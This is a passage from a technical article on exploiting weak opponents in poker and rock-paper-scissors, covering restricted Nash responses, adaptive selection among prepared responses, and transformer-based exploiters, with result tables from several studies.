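| Above 2/3 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

When p is below 1/3, the opponent can still play each action a third of the time overall by choosing Rock less often when he is free, which leaves the player nothing to exploit. At p = 1/2, he plays Rock at least half the time, so he can no longer balance his actions. The middle strategy then scores 1/2 × 2/3 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while uniform play and always playing Paper both score 0. When p is above 2/3, the model is so likely to be right that always playing Paper is worth the risk.

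The next table shows the most she can gain at each level of exploitability. The last column gives the gain from a simpler method, which chooses at random between the uniform mixture and always-Paper.

| Exploitability | Highest possible gain | Gain from simple mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

She gets two thirds of the gain by accepting the first third of the exploitability. At first she plays Paper in place of Scissors, which loses to Rock. Once she has stopped playing Scissors, she can play more Paper only by playing less Rock, which ties with the model but protects her against Scissors. Each further shift toward Paper therefore gains her less and makes her more exploitable than the earlier shifts did.

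Changing p doesn't give a developer full control over this trade-off. No value of p guarantees the strategy with exploitability 1/6. At exactly p = 1/3, every strategy on the first part of the curve is an equilibrium strategy, so the one the developer gets depends on the solver. The developer can instead reach 1/6 by mixing the first two strategies in equal parts.

### What it achieved in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. To build each model, they recorded a program's play, typically for five million hands, and counted how often it took each action in a simplified version of the game. Where they had no data, they assumed the program would call.

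The opponent in those recorded hands also mattered. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007) found that recordings of a program called PsOpti4 playing itself were useless for learning to beat it. A program playing itself often folds, which ends the hand, and rarely reaches unusual situations. Recordings of it playing a simple opponent that never folded, and called and raised equally often, worked much better.

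As in rock-paper-scissors, giving up a little in winnings greatly reduced exploitability. Against the model of PsOpti4, lowering p from 1 to 0.99 reduced exploitability drastically, probably because even an opponent that is rarely free to depart from the model can exploit mistakes in situations the model never reaches.

For the main test, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the simplified game. (Always folding loses 750.) They then played the responses in the full game against their intended targets and seven other programs. The table compares them with approximate best responses, which correspond to p = 1:

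| Target | Equilibrium strategy against target | Best response against target | Restricted Nash against target | Best response against the other seven | Restricted Nash against the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −167 | 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −63 | 32 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −472 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −318 | 11 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | −11 | 52 |
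| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −30 | 50 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | −2 | 57 |

Every best response loses on average to the programs it wasn't built for, while every restricted Nash response wins. But the equilibrium strategy still wins between 2 and 47 more than the restricted Nash responses against the same seven programs, with the largest differences for the responses to A60 and A80. The limit of 100 applies only to the simplified game, so an opponent in the full game might win more.

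A best response can win much less when its model of the opponent is slightly wrong. The same algorithm produced S1239 and S1399, which differ only in how long it ran. The best response to S1399 wins 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. The restricted Nash responses win 105 and 111, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses the two programs share.

Milec and colleagues adapted the method to search during play, so that it can respond to a new model without solving the whole game. In Leduc poker with p = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain, far below the guaranteed limit. The program must keep the parts of the game it has already searched, because the usual safeguards for search give wrong estimates of exploitability when the player accepts some risk on purpose. The method is therefore practical for poker but not for long games such as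 Stratego.

### Choosing among prepared responses

A restricted Nash response requires a model of the opponent, but in a competition the opponent may be unknown. A match in the Annual Computer Poker Competition lasted 3,000 hands, far too few for a program to learn an opponent's whole strategy. In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) avoid this problem with a method they call implicit modelling. They prepare a few robust responses in advance and estimate only how much each would win from the current opponent.

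Bard and colleagues began with records of 13 programs from the 2010 competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each. For each program they computed a data biased response, a refinement that Johanson and Bowling introduced in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. It uses a separate p for each information set instead of a single p for the whole game. Each p rises with the number of observations at that information set, so the player relies on the model only where there is evidence for it. Bard and colleagues again aimed for an exploitability of about 100, this time in thousandths of a big blind. The same computation produces a mimic, a strategy that imitates the recorded program.

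They then reduced the set to four responses. To score a set, they took the winnings of its best response against each mimic and added them up. They started with no responses and repeatedly added the one that raised this score most. The following invented example shows why that isn't the same as picking the responses with the highest totals:

| | Mimic 1 | Mimic 2 | Mimic 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
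| **Response A** | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| **Response B** | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| **Response C** | 0 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The method picks A first. Adding B would raise the score only from 100 to 110, because A already does well against the first mimic. Adding C would raise it to 140, so the method picks C second, even though C has the lowest total.

Greedy selection is much safer here than when choosing training opponents, where an extra strategy can make the player worse. An extra response never lowers this score, and it adds less as the set grows. A standard theorem therefore guarantees that the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for its size. However, the score assumes that the player knows which response to use.

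During a match, the program has to learn which of its responses wins the most against the current opponent. Bard and colleagues use a version of Exp4, a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The program plays a mixture of its responses and shifts weight towards those with the highest estimated winnings. After each hand, it updates every response's estimate. If a response would have been twice as likely as the mixture to make the same bets, the result counts double for that response. The program also estimates what would have happened if it had held other private cards or folded earlier, which reduces the effect of luck. Every response keeps a weight of at least 2%, so the program continues to collect evidence about all of them.

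In thousandths of a big blind per hand, the average winnings against the mimics were:

| Player | Against the four mimics matching the small set | Against all the mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 369 | 174 |
| One fixed response to the four programs' pooled data | 683 | 275 |
| Adaptive, with the full set of responses | 660 | 290 |
| Adaptive, with four responses | 733 | 293 |

Four responses did as well as the full set against all the mimics, and better against the four they were built for, because the program had fewer options to try. Against all the mimics, the single fixed response achieved about 85% of the improvement over the equilibrium strategy, so most of the benefit came from preparing for weak play at all, and adapting during the match added the rest.

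After the 2011 competition, Bard and colleagues also played both adaptive programs against its entrants. The program with four responses averaged 317, ahead of the strongest rival's 277, so it would have won the event for total winnings. The program with the full set averaged 290, but its lead over its closest rival was within the margin of error. The group's actual entry had come third with 224. The 2011 field was partly familiar, since entrants such as Slumbot, Sartre and LittleRock had also been among the 2010 programs used for training.

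This design limits how much the program can lose from a wrong guess. A mixture of responses is never more exploitable than the most exploitable response in it, so even an opponent who misleads the program can win only about 100 per hand on average, at least in the simplified game.

### Learning to adapt from a pool of opponents

More recent programs use a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, instead of a list of prepared responses. It learns to read the history of play and adjust to the opponent. The opponents it trains against determine which weaknesses it learns to recognise.

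*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used opponents that played either random strategies or intermediate strategies saved while CFR and PSRO were solving the game. An ordinary reinforcement learner trained against each opponent, and a transformer learned to predict the learner's next action from its whole training history. The transformer could then improve against a new opponent during play without changing its weights. In small poker games and five-card Goofspiel, it won more from weak opponents than an equilibrium strategy did, and it did about as well as one against an equilibrium opponent. However, the supposedly unfamiliar test opponents were randomly sampled strategies, so they may have been much like the random ones used in training.

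In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) generated many candidate opponents by altering an equilibrium strategy for Leduc poker in six directions, such as calling or raising too often. They sorted the candidates by exploitability and kept 50 at even intervals between 0.15 and 1.26 big blinds per hand, so the learner practices against both subtle and obvious mistakes.

StratFormer first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing the equilibrium strategy. It then learns from a blend of two targets, the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The weight on the equilibrium strategy is

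0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40),

where ε is the opponent's exploitability. It is 0.175 for an opponent with an exploitability of 0.20, and 0 for anyone at 0.40 or above. At each decision, the strategy that best fits both targets is essentially their weighted average. This is the simple mixing that gained only half as much as the restricted Nash response in rock-paper-scissors at an exploitability of 1/3.

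Against 12 new opponents made in the same way, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did. Most of that gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against which it won 0.821 more, and without that opponent the average gain is 0.041. Against an opponent that called moderately too often, it did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy, probably because StratFormer bluffed too often.

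Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, combined three kinds of training opponent: a small league of the strongest past versions, a larger store of other past versions, and hand-written players based on familiar poker types. In Leduc poker there were eight of these types, including a "maniac" who nearly always raises and a "calling station" who always calls. Murgoci and colleagues tested the trained player against these eight and 12 new ones, with and without access to earlier hands. The average winnings in big blinds per hand were:

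| Player | Eight training types | Twelve new types |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each type | 1.53 | 1.92 |

The history of play accounts for about half of AlphaExploitem's winnings. Without that history, the program did no better than the equilibrium strategy against opponent types it had not seen in training. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that AlphaExploitem exploits new types as well as it does familiar ones, but more could be won from the new types. The program won 72% of what was available from the training types and 60% from the new ones. In Kuhn poker the gap was much larger, with over 90% won from the training types and about half from the new ones.

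StratFormer and AlphaExploitem don't report exploitability, and In-Context Exploiter doesn't include it in its main results. The researchers tested safety by playing their agents against an equilibrium strategy. StratFormer did 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy did against itself, and AlphaExploitem nearly broke even in Leduc poker. But matches against an equilibrium opponent give little evidence of how an agent would do in the worst case.

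The worst case for an adaptive player includes opponents who change style to mislead her. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with the uniform mixture and switches to Paper after seeing ten Rocks in a row. Her opponent can break even on average while playing those ten Rocks, then win with Scissors until she notices. StratFormer may be vulnerable to a similar trick, because its training puts no weight on the equilibrium strategy once an opponent looks weak enough. Measuring the risk would require a best response that plans over a whole session instead of a single hand, a much larger computation even in Leduc poker.
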